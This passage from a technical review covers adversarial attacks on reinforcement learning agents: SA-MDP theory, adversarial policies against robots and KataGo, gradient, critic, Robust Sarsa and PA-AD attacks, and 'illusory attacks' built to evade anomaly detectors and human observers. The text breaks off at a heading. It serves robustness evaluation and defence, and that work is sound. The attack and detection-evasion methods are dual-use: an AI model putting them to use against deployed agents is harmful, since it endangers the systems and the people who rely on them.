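The minimum is the attacker's choice. Any initial guess for V converges to the correct values if the right-hand side is applied repeatedly, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Zhang and colleagues also show that the attacker's own problem is an ordinary MDP. Its states are the true states, its actions are the observations in B(s), and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Every finite discounted MDP has a deterministic memoryless solution, so the strongest attacker against such an agent needs neither randomness nor memory. Practical attack algorithms are designed to approximate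 this solution.

If the attacker's rule is fixed, the agent only has a POMDP to solve. In an SA-MDP, the attacker's rule changes whenever the agent changes its policy, so no single POMDP describes the problem. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) describes this as a Stackelberg game, in which the agent leads by committing to a policy and the attacker follows by choosing the best reply. The agent also cannot calculate a belief with Bayes' rule, because that requires O(o | s), which depends on the attacker's rule, and a deployed agent does not know that rule.

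### A three-state example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the model with three states and two actions. Action A1 keeps the agent in its current state, and A2 moves it to the next state in the cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 1. The agent earns a reward of 1 for taking A2 in state 1 or A1 in states 2 and 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker may show the agent any state at any time.

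An agent that sees the state takes A2 in state 1 and A1 elsewhere. It earns 1 at every step, for a return of 100 from any start. If an attacker shows it "2" in state 1 and "1" in states 2 and 3, its return falls to 0 from every start. In state 2 the agent sees "1", so it takes A2, earns nothing and moves to state 3, where the same thing happens. In state 1 it sees "2", so it takes A1 and stays there forever.

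An agent that knew this rule could undo it by taking A2 when it sees "2" and A1 when it sees "1". This policy solves the POMDP and would bring the return back to 100. But an attacker who adapts would then show "1" in state 1 and "2" in the other two states, and the return would fall back to 0. Any deterministic memoryless policy that uses both actions has this weakness, because the attacker can always show an observation that triggers the wrong action.

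Changing the observations doesn't affect a policy that flips a coin at every step, because the policy ignores them. It earns an average of half a point per step, or 50 in total, with or without an attacker.

| Memoryless policy | Attacked return from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the MDP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always A2 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Fair coin flip | 50 | 50 | 50 |
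| A1 with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Always A1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

From state 1, every deterministic memoryless policy does worse than the coin flip, so an agent under attack may need randomness, just as an agent with aliased states may. An agent that ignores its observations and takes A1 nine times out of ten does better than the coin flip from every starting state, because staying is right in two of the three states and an occasional A2 gets it out of state 1.

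No memoryless policy is best from every starting state. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must take A1 whatever it observes, but then it earns nothing from state 1. Zhang and colleagues use this example to prove that an SA-MDP may have no optimal memoryless policy, even if the agent can randomise.

Which states the attacker can make look alike matters more here than the size of the perturbation set. If the attacker could do this only with states 2 and 3, the best policy for the MDP would still earn its full return, because A1 is the best action in both. If the attacker could do it only with states 1 and 2, it could trap an agent in state 1 and reduce the agent's return from there to 0.

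### How much a change in the policy can cost

The coin flip is safe because the attacker cannot change the probabilities of its actions. Zhang and colleagues generalise this into a bound on the return an attack can take away:

max over s of [V_clean(s) − V_attacked(s)] ≤ α · max over s and o ∈ B(s) of D_TV(π(· | s), π(· | o)),

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |R|.

D_TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. It is 0 if a perturbed observation leaves the policy's action probabilities unchanged, and 1 if it makes the policy choose only actions it would otherwise never choose. The bound motivates a common defence, which is to penalise these changes in action probabilities during training.

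The bound is a very loose guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802, but no agent can lose more than its entire return, which is at most 100. The bound is uninformative once D_TV exceeds 100/19,802, or about 0.005, which corresponds to the policy changing its action roughly once in 200 steps.

A simpler argument gives a tighter limit. Suppose that an attack changes the agent's action with probability at most D at each step. Until the first changed action, the agent does exactly what it would have done anyway, and afterwards it loses at most 1 per step. The loss is then at most

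1/(1 − γ) − (1 − D)/(1 − γ(1 − D)).

For D = 0.005 this limit is 33, whereas the theorem gives 99. For D = 0.1 it is 92, still below 100. An environment where a single wrong action ends all further reward reaches the limit exactly, so even a very stable policy can lose a third of its return. In an environment where wrong actions have little effect on reward, the loss may be close to zero for the same D. The return under attack therefore has to be measured directly, because it can't be inferred from how much the policy changes.

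Neither bound measures how good the clean return was. The coin-flip policy, for example, is perfectly stable but gets half of the available return.

### When the tiger's growls are false

The Tiger problem shows that the effect of an attack depends heavily on whether the agent can work out what the attacker is doing. In the version that ends when a door opens, consider an agent that trusts what it hears and waits until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. Without interference, this agent earns 4.0 on average.

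If an attacker flips every growl, two growls that seem to come from the left really came from the right, so the tiger is on the right with probability 0.970. The agent opens the right door expecting to earn 6.7, but its true expected reward is 0.030 × 10 − 0.970 × 100 = −96.7. The penalties for listening bring the expected total to −99.4.

An agent that knows the growls are reversed can reverse them back and lose nothing. An attacker who knows where the tiger is could do slightly more harm to a trusting agent by making every growl come from the wrong side. But an agent that knew about this attack would have a perfect sensor instead of an imperfect one, so it could listen once and open the safe door.

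If the attacker instead flips each growl with probability ½, the growls carry no information. The agent hears the tiger on the left with probability 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.5, whichever side it is on. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the belief at 0.5 however long the agent listens, and no memory or network can do better, even if the agent knows exactly what the attacker is doing.

| Falsification | Return of a trusting agent | Best return for an agent that knows the rule |
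|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Every growl flipped | −99.4 | 5.2 |
| Every growl from the wrong side | −102 | 9 |
| Each growl flipped with probability ½ | −49 | −45 |
| One coin toss per round: flip all or none | −47.7 | −45 |

The attacker in the last row is harder to notice than the one above it. Two growls in a round still agree 74.5% of the time, the same rate as without an attack, so the consistency check described earlier doesn't detect it. When the attacker flips each growl separately, agreement falls to 50% and the check detects the attack.

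### Random falsification during training

In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Lu, Lai and Xu (2025) apply the same principle to an agent that is still learning. They argue that a victim that knows about a deterministic falsification can reverse it, so the attacker should falsify at random.

In this model, the true table of transition probabilities, X, is drawn at random from a finite set Ω, and the victim knows how likely each table is. The attacker then draws a false table, Y, with probabilities that depend on X, and the victim's environment behaves like Y throughout training. The attacker chooses these probabilities to minimise the mutual information I(X; Y), the average amount that Y reveals about X, while keeping the expected cost of the falsification within a limit. The attack is named after rate-distortion theory, the branch of information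 theory that studies such trade-offs.

The victim's regret R is the expected return it loses by not knowing X, measured from the starting state where the loss is largest. Lu and colleagues prove that

R ≥ ε · Pₑ, where H(Pₑ) + Pₑ log |Ω| ≥ H(X) − I(X; Y).

Pₑ is the probability that the best possible guess at X from Y is wrong, H measures uncertainty in bits, and ε is the smallest loss from following the wrong policy. With two equally likely tables and no mutual information, the inequality guarantees an error probability of at least 0.23. The actual probability is ½, so the attack can do more damage than the bound indicates. In an example of this kind with three states and three actions, the regret was 3.84, or 44.3% of the optimal value.

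"Invincible" here means that no amount of reasoning about the training data helps the victim. The proof assumes that each possible table has its own best policy and that every other policy loses more than ε. It also assumes that the victim stops learning after training. An agent that kept learning from accurate observations after deployment could gradually find out which table was true.

The guarantee also fails if anything else reveals X. As an easy way to carry out the attack, Lu and colleagues suggest picking one random relabelling of the states and applying it to every observation during training. The attack as they describe it leaves rewards unchanged, and in their test with three states, the rewards were 1.0 to 1.3 in one state, 2.0 to 2.3 in another and 3.0 to 3.3 in the third. A victim that knew these rewards could have identified each state from its reward and undone the relabelling,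 but their victim estimated the transitions from the falsified states alone.

### What the agent gains from remembering

Memory lets an agent check whether successive observations fit together. Sun and Zheng have the agent keep a set of states it could be in, without assigning them probabilities. After each action, it works out every state it could have reached, then removes those that could not have produced the new observation.

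Suppose a robot moves along a row of numbered cells and an attacker can shift its reported position by up to two cells. If the robot receives "10", it is somewhere from 8 to 12. It then moves one cell to the right, which makes the range 9 to 13. If it now receives "14", it must be between 12 and 16, so only 12 and 13 remain. If the attacker had kept the same shift and reported "11", the range would still be 9 to 13. Remembering earlier reports helps the robot narrow down its position when the shift changes suddenly, but a consistent shift reveals less, so memory limits an attacker without removing the threat.

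An agent with memory can also rely on what it knew at the start. In the three-state example, an agent that knows it starts in state 1 can take A2 once and then A1 forever, earning 100 without using any observations. The same plan earns nothing from state 3, because A2 takes the agent to state 1 and A1 keeps it there.

Zhang and colleagues proved their result only for memoryless policies, which left open whether a policy that uses the history could be best from every starting state. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues settled the question in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (September 2026), using the same three states. A policy that is best from state 3 must earn 100 there, so it must take A1 at every step whatever the attacker reports. To earn anything from state 1, the policy must also take A2 at some point, even if every observation so far has been "1". But an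 attacker can produce that same history in state 3 by reporting "1" every time, and the policy would then take A2 there and lose reward. So no policy can be best from both states, even if it uses the full history.

A best policy does exist once the probabilities of the starting states are known. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that this policy is one half of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. If all three states in the example are equally likely at the start, the equilibrium return is 66.7. In this equilibrium, the attacker reports the same state every time, so the agent learns nothing from the reports and always takes A1.

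Such equilibria can be computed by converting the SA-MDP into a type of game that existing software can solve, in which one player sees everything and the other sees only part of it. Each step becomes two half-steps, with the attacker choosing a report in the first and the agent acting in the second. The algorithm keeps lower and upper bounds on the value of the game and stops when they are close enough, so the user knows how far the result can be from the true equilibrium.

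Experiments show that using the history can help either the agent or the attacker. In a small game with two decisions, the agent's equilibrium return was 0.25 when both players were memoryless and 0 when both could use the history. The attacker benefited more because it could adapt its false reports to the agent's first action.

In the Atari game Freeway, history helped the agent. With the standard settings, the agent could follow a fixed list of moves and ignore the screen, so no perturbation could hurt it. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore started the game at random from one of two similar screens and gave the attacker a budget just large enough to confuse them. The agent's return was 0.857 without an attacker, about 0.759 when both players were memoryless and 0.817 when both used the history, which recovered roughly three fifths of the lost return. However, the game lasted only 12 decisions,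 with each action held for 30 frames.

Longer games quickly take too long to solve. On randomly generated games with four actions, solving took 1.5 seconds for six steps, 52 seconds for eight and about 2,200 seconds for ten. For now, these equilibria are more useful for showing what an ideal agent could achieve in a small problem than for building an agent.

### Attacks through accurate observations

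An agent may be vulnerable to attack even when its observations are accurate. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Policies* with pairs of simulated robots that compete in simple sports. The attacker could not edit the victim's observations and controlled only the opposing robot, whose joint positions the victim observed accurately.

In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker beat the runner 47% of the time, while an adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It learned to fall to the ground and lie in contorted positions, and the runner then fell over or went off course. The adversarial blocker trained for less than 3% as many steps as the runner.

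The adversary had found particular positions that made the runner fail. Unfamiliar behavior alone does not explain the failure, since opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of these games.

Gleave and colleagues then masked the opponent's position in the runner's observation by replacing it with a constant. The masked runner beat the same adversary 99% of the time. Masking hid more of the state from the runner, yet it almost eliminated the harm. The runner had therefore been vulnerable because the opponent could influence its input, not because it lacked information.

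Masking is a poor general defence because the runner sometimes needs to see its opponent. Against the normal blocker, the masked runner lost 78% of the time, compared with 47% for the unmasked runner. The masked runner's 99% win rate against the adversary was also measured with an adversary trained against the unmasked runner, so it might not withstand one trained to block its path physically.

The robots did not see the full state, because their observations left out how fast the opponent's joints were moving. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids this by using a small simulated world in which a robot sees the full state, including a simulated person. The researchers trained five robots alongside a simulated person who moved at random, then trained adversarial simulated people against each robot. In a typical failure, the person loitered near a corner and the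 robot froze.

### Go programs that see the whole board

The board game Go provides stronger evidence, because the victims play far better than any human. A Go program sees every stone, its opponent can make only legal moves, and nobody falsifies its input. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an adversary that reliably defeated KataGo, the strongest open-source program. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that this adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. That version searched about 4,096 positions before each move, and 64 would already have made it superhuman.

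The adversary lets the program build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring. The program misjudges how safe the ring is until it can no longer save it. More search did not fully prevent the attack, which could succeed even when KataGo used up to ten million search steps per move, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

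Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, and new adversaries overcame all of them:

- KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original adversary, but a retrained one still won 56% of games against a May 2024 version at 65,536 search steps per move.
- The researchers trained a program and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. A fresh adversary then beat the program in 81% of games at 512 search steps, after using less than 5% as much computation as the program's training.
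- They replaced KataGo's image network with a vision transformer, a different kind of network. It lost to the same class of attack.

Human players can easily learn to defend against the ring attack, so the board contains the information the program needs, and the program fails because of how it has learned to use that information. The transformer was also vulnerable, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that trains against copies of itself rarely encounters positions that those copies would not create.

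Another adversary won 91% of games at 512 search steps against a December 2023 version of KataGo by exploiting a different mistake. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier position prevented KataGo from recapturing. KataGo's input marks the moves this rule forbids, so here too KataGo had the relevant information but misused it.

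### The channel and the policy

An attack on a trained agent requires some part of the input that the attacker can influence and a policy that responds badly to that influence. Masking kept the attacker's influence from reaching the runner. The coin flip left the input open to influence but did not respond to it. Both prevented the attack but reduced ordinary performance.

An attack can therefore succeed without a gap between observation and state, but the gap determines whether a better policy could prevent the loss. A stronger Go player would avoid the trap with the same view of the board. But if an attacker flips each growl in the Tiger problem with probability ½, the growls no longer carry any information about where the tiger is, and even a stronger player would do no better than −45.

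Anyone investigating a successful attack can therefore ask whether an ideal agent with the same inputs would also have lost. If so, more training will not help, and the agent needs another sensor, a more secure connection or a smaller perturbation set. If not, the fault is in the policy, and better training might fix it, although the Go results show how difficult that can be. Many real attacks involve both problems. A perturbed camera image may still show clearly where the road goes, while the policy steers the car off it.

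### How attackers reach the observation

Gleave and colleagues point out that an attacker usually cannot edit another agent's observations directly. A pedestrian can affect what a self-driving car's camera records, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear from the image. A trader can place orders that appear in a rival program's market data, but cannot alter anyone else's orders. Sun and Zheng say that, in practice, an attacker could change observations directly by exploiting defects in sensors and communication channels.

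| Route | What the attacker does | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Feeds it a false signal, such as a false GPS position | What the sensor can register |
| Connection between sensor and policy | Alters readings on the way | Access to the device or network |
| Surroundings | Places or moves objects that the sensor then records accurately | Physics, and the risk that someone notices |
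| Another agent's behaviour | Acts in a way that misleads the victim | The rules of the game, road or market |
| Training | Falsifies observations while the agent learns | Access before deployment |

The SA-MDP best fits attacks on the sensor and the connection, because an attacker there can change the observation without changing the state. An opponent who lies down changes the state itself, and the victim observes the change accurately. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) likewise separates attacks on observations from attacks on the environment's dynamics, which change what happens after an action.

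The attacker's route should also determine the perturbation set B(s). Researchers often let B(s) contain every image in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount. This set is reasonable for an attacker who has broken into the connection and wants to stay unnoticed. But it includes changes that an attacker standing in front of the camera could not physically make, and it excludes large changes that they could make easily. A test with small pixel changes therefore reveals little about how a robot will react to an opponent lying on the ground.

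## Measuring how far perturbed observations can lower an agent's return

The bounds in the previous section are too loose to show how much an attack would cost a particular agent, so a builder has to attack the agent and measure its return. Any single attack gives only an upper limit on the worst-case return. If the strongest attack tried leaves the agent with 700 points, the worst possible attack leaves it with 700 or fewer. The evaluation goes as follows:

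1. Decide what the attacker knows about the agent and its environment.
2. Fix the perturbation set B(s), and use the same set for every agent in the comparison.
3. Run attacks of rising strength, from random noise to an attacker trained against this particular agent.
4. Run enough episodes to measure each return accurately, and repeat the test on several independently trained agents.
5. Report the clean return and the attacked return together, along with the attack and its budget.

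The builder can first test the attack code on the three-state example from the previous section, where the attack should reduce the return of the MDP's best policy from 100 to 0.

### What the attacker knows and may change

A white-box attacker knows the policy network and can calculate how each input affects its output. A black-box attacker can only watch the agent act or send it observations. An intermediate attacker trains a copy of the agent, computes perturbations on it and applies them to the original. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, tested how well perturbations carry over from one DQN to another with a similar design and the same stored experience. More than 70% of those made for the first network also affected the second. Shared training data made this an easy case, but it shows that keeping the network secret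 is weak protection, so white-box tests are the safer default.

The usual perturbation set lets every entry of the observation change by at most ε, but the physical size of that change depends on how the observations are scaled. In the robot experiments below, ε applies to normalised readings. If the normalisation divides each reading by its standard deviation, ε = 0.075 allows an error of up to 7.5% of that standard deviation. Converting this back into degrees or metres shows whether a real attacker or a faulty sensor could cause it.

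Some researchers instead limit the length of the whole vector of changes. If all 28,224 inputs of DQN change by 1/255, the vector has length √28,224/255, or about 0.66. Limiting the length to 0.05 is therefore much stricter for images than limiting the change in each pixel to 0.05.

### Random noise and gradient attacks

Random noise is the weakest useful attack because it ignores how the agent responds. A gradient attack calculates which direction of change in each input would make the agent's preferred action less likely, then moves every input that way:

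o′ = o + ε · sign(∇ₒL).

L is a loss that rises as the preferred action becomes less likely, and ∇ₒL is its gradient with respect to the observation. This one-step method is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

Gradient attacks do more harm than random noise largely because agents have many inputs. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions using a weighted sum of its inputs, where every weight has size w. If n inputs each change by ε in the most harmful direction, the sum changes by nεw. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically changes by only √n·εw. The gradient attack is therefore stronger by a factor of √n, which is 168 for DQN's stacked frames but only 3.3 for a robot with 11 readings. Real networks are not linear, but the calculation suggests that testing with random noise is especially uninformative for agents that see images.

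*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang et al., 2017) used FGSM to perturb the observations of agents trained with three algorithms on four Atari games. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 per pixel often cut the return by half or more. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, and DQN's were the most vulnerable. Each average return came from only ten episodes.

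An attacker would need access to the numbers after the software had converted the image for the network to make a change as small as 0.001. Editing an ordinary 8-bit image file would not work, because neighbouring brightness levels differ by 1/255, or about 0.004, and rounding would remove the change.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the observation in several small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and moving the observation back into B(s) whenever it leaves. Zhang and colleagues (2020) used PGD with ten steps and a budget of 1/255, a single brightness level, against undefended DQN agents. The return in Pong fell from +21 to −21, the lowest possible score. In Freeway it fell from 34 to 0, and in BankHeist from 1,308 to 56.

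### Finding the most harmful action

Making the preferred action less likely does little harm if the next-best action is almost as good. A critic attack instead searches for the observation o that minimizes Q(s, π(o)), the value in the true state s of the action the agent takes after seeing o. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier version mistakenly used Q(o, π(o)), which values the action as if the false observation were the true state. Their corrected version was more successful.

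The critic attack's effectiveness depends on the quality of its critic. Agents trained with PPO have an estimate V(s) of each state's value but no Q function, so testers sometimes search for an observation with a low V. This finds observations that look like bad situations, but they may not cause the agent to act badly. For example, a driving agent whose observation falsely shows a wall ahead might slow down.

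The maximal action difference (MAD) attack does not need a critic. It searches B(s) for the observation that changes the action probabilities most, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

D_KL(π(· | s) ‖ π(· | o)) = Σₐ π(a | s) log[π(a | s)/π(a | o)].

For robots with continuous actions, PPO usually draws each action from a normal distribution with a fixed spread. MAD then maximises the squared distance between the average actions with and without the perturbation, scaled by that spread. The distance and its gradient are both 0 at the true observation, so a plain gradient search starting there would never move. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to each step. MAD's weakness is that the largest change in action may not be the most harmful, since a slight turn beside a cliff is more dangerous than a sharp turn in an empty car park.

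Robust Sarsa first learns a new value function for the fixed policy, then uses it in a critic attack. The tester records the agent's normal behaviour and trains Q to minimise

[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ · max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]².

The first term is the usual temporal difference error. The second penalises large jumps in Q between similar actions, so that the gradient of Q points towards actions that really are worse instead of reflecting quirks of the network. "Robust" here describes the attacker's value function, not the agent.

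Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran all these attacks on three undefended PPO agents that control simulated robots, with 50 episodes per figure:

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Critic | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| MAD | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |
| Robust Sarsa with MAD | 734 | 927 | 884 |

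An agent's resistance to several weak attacks is poor evidence that it is robust. On Hopper, the agent keeps 92% of its return under random noise but only 23% under the strongest attack. Walker2d shows the problem more clearly, because three different attacks left the agent with at least 96% of its return, while Robust Sarsa lowered its return by four fifths with the same budget.

### Training an attacker

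Even Robust Sarsa can miss the most damaging attack, because its value function assumes that the agent's observations will be accurate from the next step on. Suppose a robot reaches a fork with three paths. The first, which it prefers, earns 10, and the second earns 5. The third crosses a narrow bridge and earns 8 if the robot's observations are accurate, but a false observation on the bridge makes it fall and lose 100. Robust Sarsa steers the robot onto the second path, because 5 is the lowest of the three values. An attacker who plans ahead steers it onto the third path and then perturbs its observation again on the bridge.

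Finding the most damaging attacker of a fixed policy is an MDP, because the attacker can treat an unchanging agent as part of the environment. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore learn to plan such attacks.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained such attackers with PPO. The attacker's network receives the true state and outputs a change, which the program clips to fit B(s). The attacker needs to run many episodes against the agent but doesn't need access to the agent's network. It is optimal only in theory, because a trained network only approximates the best solution.

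A policy can be vulnerable even if it doesn't use a neural network. In a small grid world, an agent with an exact table of the best actions reached its goal every time when it observed its true position. An attacker who could shift the agent's reported position by one cell repeatedly led it into a trap.

Training an attacker is hard when observations are large, because the attacker must choose a value for every input. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces PA-AD, which splits the attacker in two. A "director" learns which way to push the agent's action, and an "actor" uses gradients to find the observation in B(s) that pushes it furthest that way. In Atari games, the director chooses among at most 18 actions instead of setting thousands of pixel values. Sun and colleagues prove that some optimal attack always pushes the policy as far as the budget allows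 in one direction, so searching only over directions does not rule out the best attack. However, the proof assumes that the actor solves its part exactly, and PA-AD needs white-box access.

Their results for undefended PPO agents, again over 50 episodes, include the attacks from both of the earlier papers:

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
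| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| MAD | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
| Directly trained attacker | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PA-AD | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

A negative return for HalfCheetah or Ant means that the attacker did more than stop the robot. Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that their attacker made the robot move away from its goal. PA-AD had its largest advantage on Ant, whose observation has 111 entries, compared with 11 for Hopper and 17 for the other two robots. The directly trained attacker was stronger than PA-AD on HalfCheetah, so a tester should run both attacks and report the lower return.

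The difference was much greater on images. With a budget of 0.0002 per pixel, about a twentieth of one brightness level, PA-AD reduced a DQN agent's score in Pong from 21 to −21. The one-step gradient attack lowered it to −10. The directly trained attacker, though optimal in theory, left the score at 20 because it had not learned a good attack in the same number of training steps.

### Attacking only some of the steps

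The attacks described so far change every observation, although in many tasks only a few decisions matter. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) tested a strategically timed attack on the DQN and A3C algorithms. In five Atari games, it lowered the return as much as attacking every step did, while interfering a quarter as often. One simple way to choose the timing is to attack when the agent strongly prefers one action, because a wrong action would then often do a lot of harm.

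A limit on the number of attacked steps is easy to add to the attacker's MDP. The attacker's state becomes the true state plus the number of attacks left, and the attacker learns during training when to use them. A report should give both the size of each perturbation and the share of steps attacked, because either figure alone can make an attack look smaller than it is.

Lin and colleagues also designed an "enchanting" attack, which lures the agent to a state the attacker has chosen. It succeeded more than 70% of the time. The return may be a poor measure of such an attack. A delivery robot that takes one parcel to the attacker's address may lose very little reward, so a better measure is how often the agent reaches the attacker's target.

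### Attacks that avoid detection

Small perturbations are hard to see in a single image, but a sequence of them can still look wrong. If a ball moves smoothly in reality and jumps about in the observations, a monitor that knows how balls move can raise an alarm. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, designed attacks that limit this evidence. Let ρ be the probability distribution of the observations and actions in a normal episode, and ρ_ν the distribution under attacker ν. An illusory attack lowers the agent's return as far as possible while keeping

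D_KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ τ,

where τ is the attacker's limit on detectability. If τ = 0, the two distributions are identical and the attack is a perfect illusory attack. No statistical test on the observations and actions can then do better than guessing.

Reversing every growl in the Tiger problem is a perfect illusory attack. The tiger is equally likely to be on either side, so reversed growls follow the same probabilities as genuine ones. The attack stays hidden only until the agent learns what was behind the door. An agent that waits for a lead of two growls meets the tiger in 3% of rounds without the attack and 97% with it, so a single encounter with the tiger is about 32 times as likely under attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues exclude such evidence by assuming that the agent receives no separate reward signal during the attack. They add that real rewards often arrive too late to prevent the damage.

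An attack that stays hidden usually can't lower the agent's return as far as one that doesn't. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' one-step example, the environment starts in the first of two states with probability ⅓ and in the second with probability ⅔. An attacker who always reports the wrong state lowers the return from 1 to 0, but the agent then sees the first state in two thirds of episodes instead of one third. After 20 episodes, the agent's observations are typically about 100 times more likely under this attack than under no attack. To stay hidden, the attacker can always lie in the first state and lie half the time in the second. The agent then sees each state as often as it would without an attack, and its return falls only to ⅙.

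The perfect illusory attacks built for simulated control tasks rely on symmetry. In the pole-balancing task CartPole, the attacker first shows the agent a mirror image of the true starting position, then runs a simulator from that false position using the agent's actions. The agent sees a pole that responds correctly to every move while the real pole falls. The attack requires an accurate simulator, symmetric starting positions and the ability to replace the whole observation.

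They also trained attackers with a limited budget, using a penalty that grows when the attack becomes too easy to detect. The KL divergence between whole episodes is hard to calculate, so in practice the penalty measures how far each false observation is from the prediction based on the previous one. To test detection, they trained an anomaly detector on normal episodes and set its false positive rate to about 3%. The figures below come from 200 episodes for each of five seeds.

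| Attack | Pendulum: return | Pendulum: episodes flagged | CartPole: return | CartPole: episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −189 | 3.2% | 500 | 3.2% |
| Trained attacker without concealment | −1,387 | 100% | 9.3 | 100% |
| Trained illusory attacker | −980 | 3.6% | 11.0 | 3.7% |
| Perfect illusory attack | −1,205 | 3.0% | 30.1 | 3.1% |

Hiding from the detector reduced the trained attacker's damage by about a third in Pendulum and by almost nothing in CartPole. But the researchers had adjusted the attack to this detector's sensitivity, so, unlike a perfect illusory attack, it might be caught by another detector.

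Franzmeyer and colleagues combined damage and detection into one score, in which every flagged episode counts as zero damage. This assumes the agent has a safe fallback and the alarm comes in time. CartPole gives one point per step, so a return of 9.3 means the pole falls after about nine steps, which leaves little time to react.

False alarms also limit how useful a detector is. If an attacker targets one episode in 1,000, a detector that catches every attack but also flags 3% of normal episodes raises about 30 false alarms for each real one. An operator may then start to ignore its alarms.

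Franzmeyer and colleagues also asked ten people unfamiliar with such attacks to judge videos of CartPole and Pendulum. Participants first watched a normal episode, then said whether the system in each later video was the same one. They reliably marked ordinary attacks as suspicious, but they marked illusory attacks about as often as normal episodes, with no statistically significant difference. With ten participants and short videos, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and an operator who knows the machine well might notice more.

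### Episodes, training runs and reporting

Running more episodes gives a more precise estimate of one agent's mean return. The undefended Hopper agent's clean return had a standard deviation of 542, so the standard error of the mean is about 77 points with 50 episodes and 171 with ten. Fifty episodes are enough to detect a fall from 3,168 to 734, but not a difference of 100 points between two defences.

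Running more episodes with one agent does not measure how much performance varies among agents trained the same way. Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore trained at least 15 PPO agents in each setting and attacked all of them. In 2021 they trained 21 and reported the one with median robustness. Anyone comparing training methods needs to know this variation, but testing a particular agent before deployment requires attacking that agent.

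Trained attackers also vary from run to run. The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues reports the lowest return from hundreds of attackers per agent. This is the right target, but picking the lowest of many noisy measurements biases the estimate slightly downward. If 100 attackers are equally strong and each measured return has a standard error of 77, the lowest will be about 190 points too low by chance. Running the strongest attacker again on fresh episodes removes the bias.

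An evaluation should report both the clean and attacked returns because either can mislead alone, as the coin-flip policy showed. Raw returns are more useful than percentage drops, which don't make sense when returns can be negative, as when Ant's return fell from 5,687 to −2,580. A curve of return against ε is better still because it shows how large a perturbation the agent can withstand before it fails.

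Even tests with random noise need to be reported with an exact description of how the noise was generated. The Hopper agents in the 2020 and 2021 papers have the same clean return and the same budget, but under random noise one had a return of 2,915 and the other 2,101. The gap is more than five standard errors, so the two tests probably generated their noise differently.

### Attacks in current use

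Researchers have not settled on one standard set of attacks. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that attacks on neural networks in general lack a unified evaluation framework, which makes methods hard to compare. A sensible minimum for simulated robots is random noise, MAD, Robust Sarsa, a directly trained attacker and PA-AD, because all of them have published results. For Atari, a sensible minimum is multi-step gradient attacks and PA-AD.

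The survey by Wu and colleagues also covers attacks that suit other kinds of attacker:

- Hussenot and colleagues add one fixed pattern to every observation. The attacker can prepare it in advance, so this tests an agent against someone who cannot compute a new perturbation at each step.
- Yamabe and colleagues' imitation attack makes the agent copy a behaviour of the attacker's choice without access to its policy. It beat the other black-box methods on most robot-arm and driving tasks.
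- Chan and colleagues estimate how much each input contributes to the total reward and perturb the most influential ones.
- You and colleagues address the blind spot in the bridge example. They argue that earlier methods assume the attacked policy performs about as well as the original, and they first construct a deceptive policy for the attack to aim at.

### Evaluation errors that give false assurance

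Several common mistakes make an agent look safer than it is, even when the tester has chosen a strong attack:

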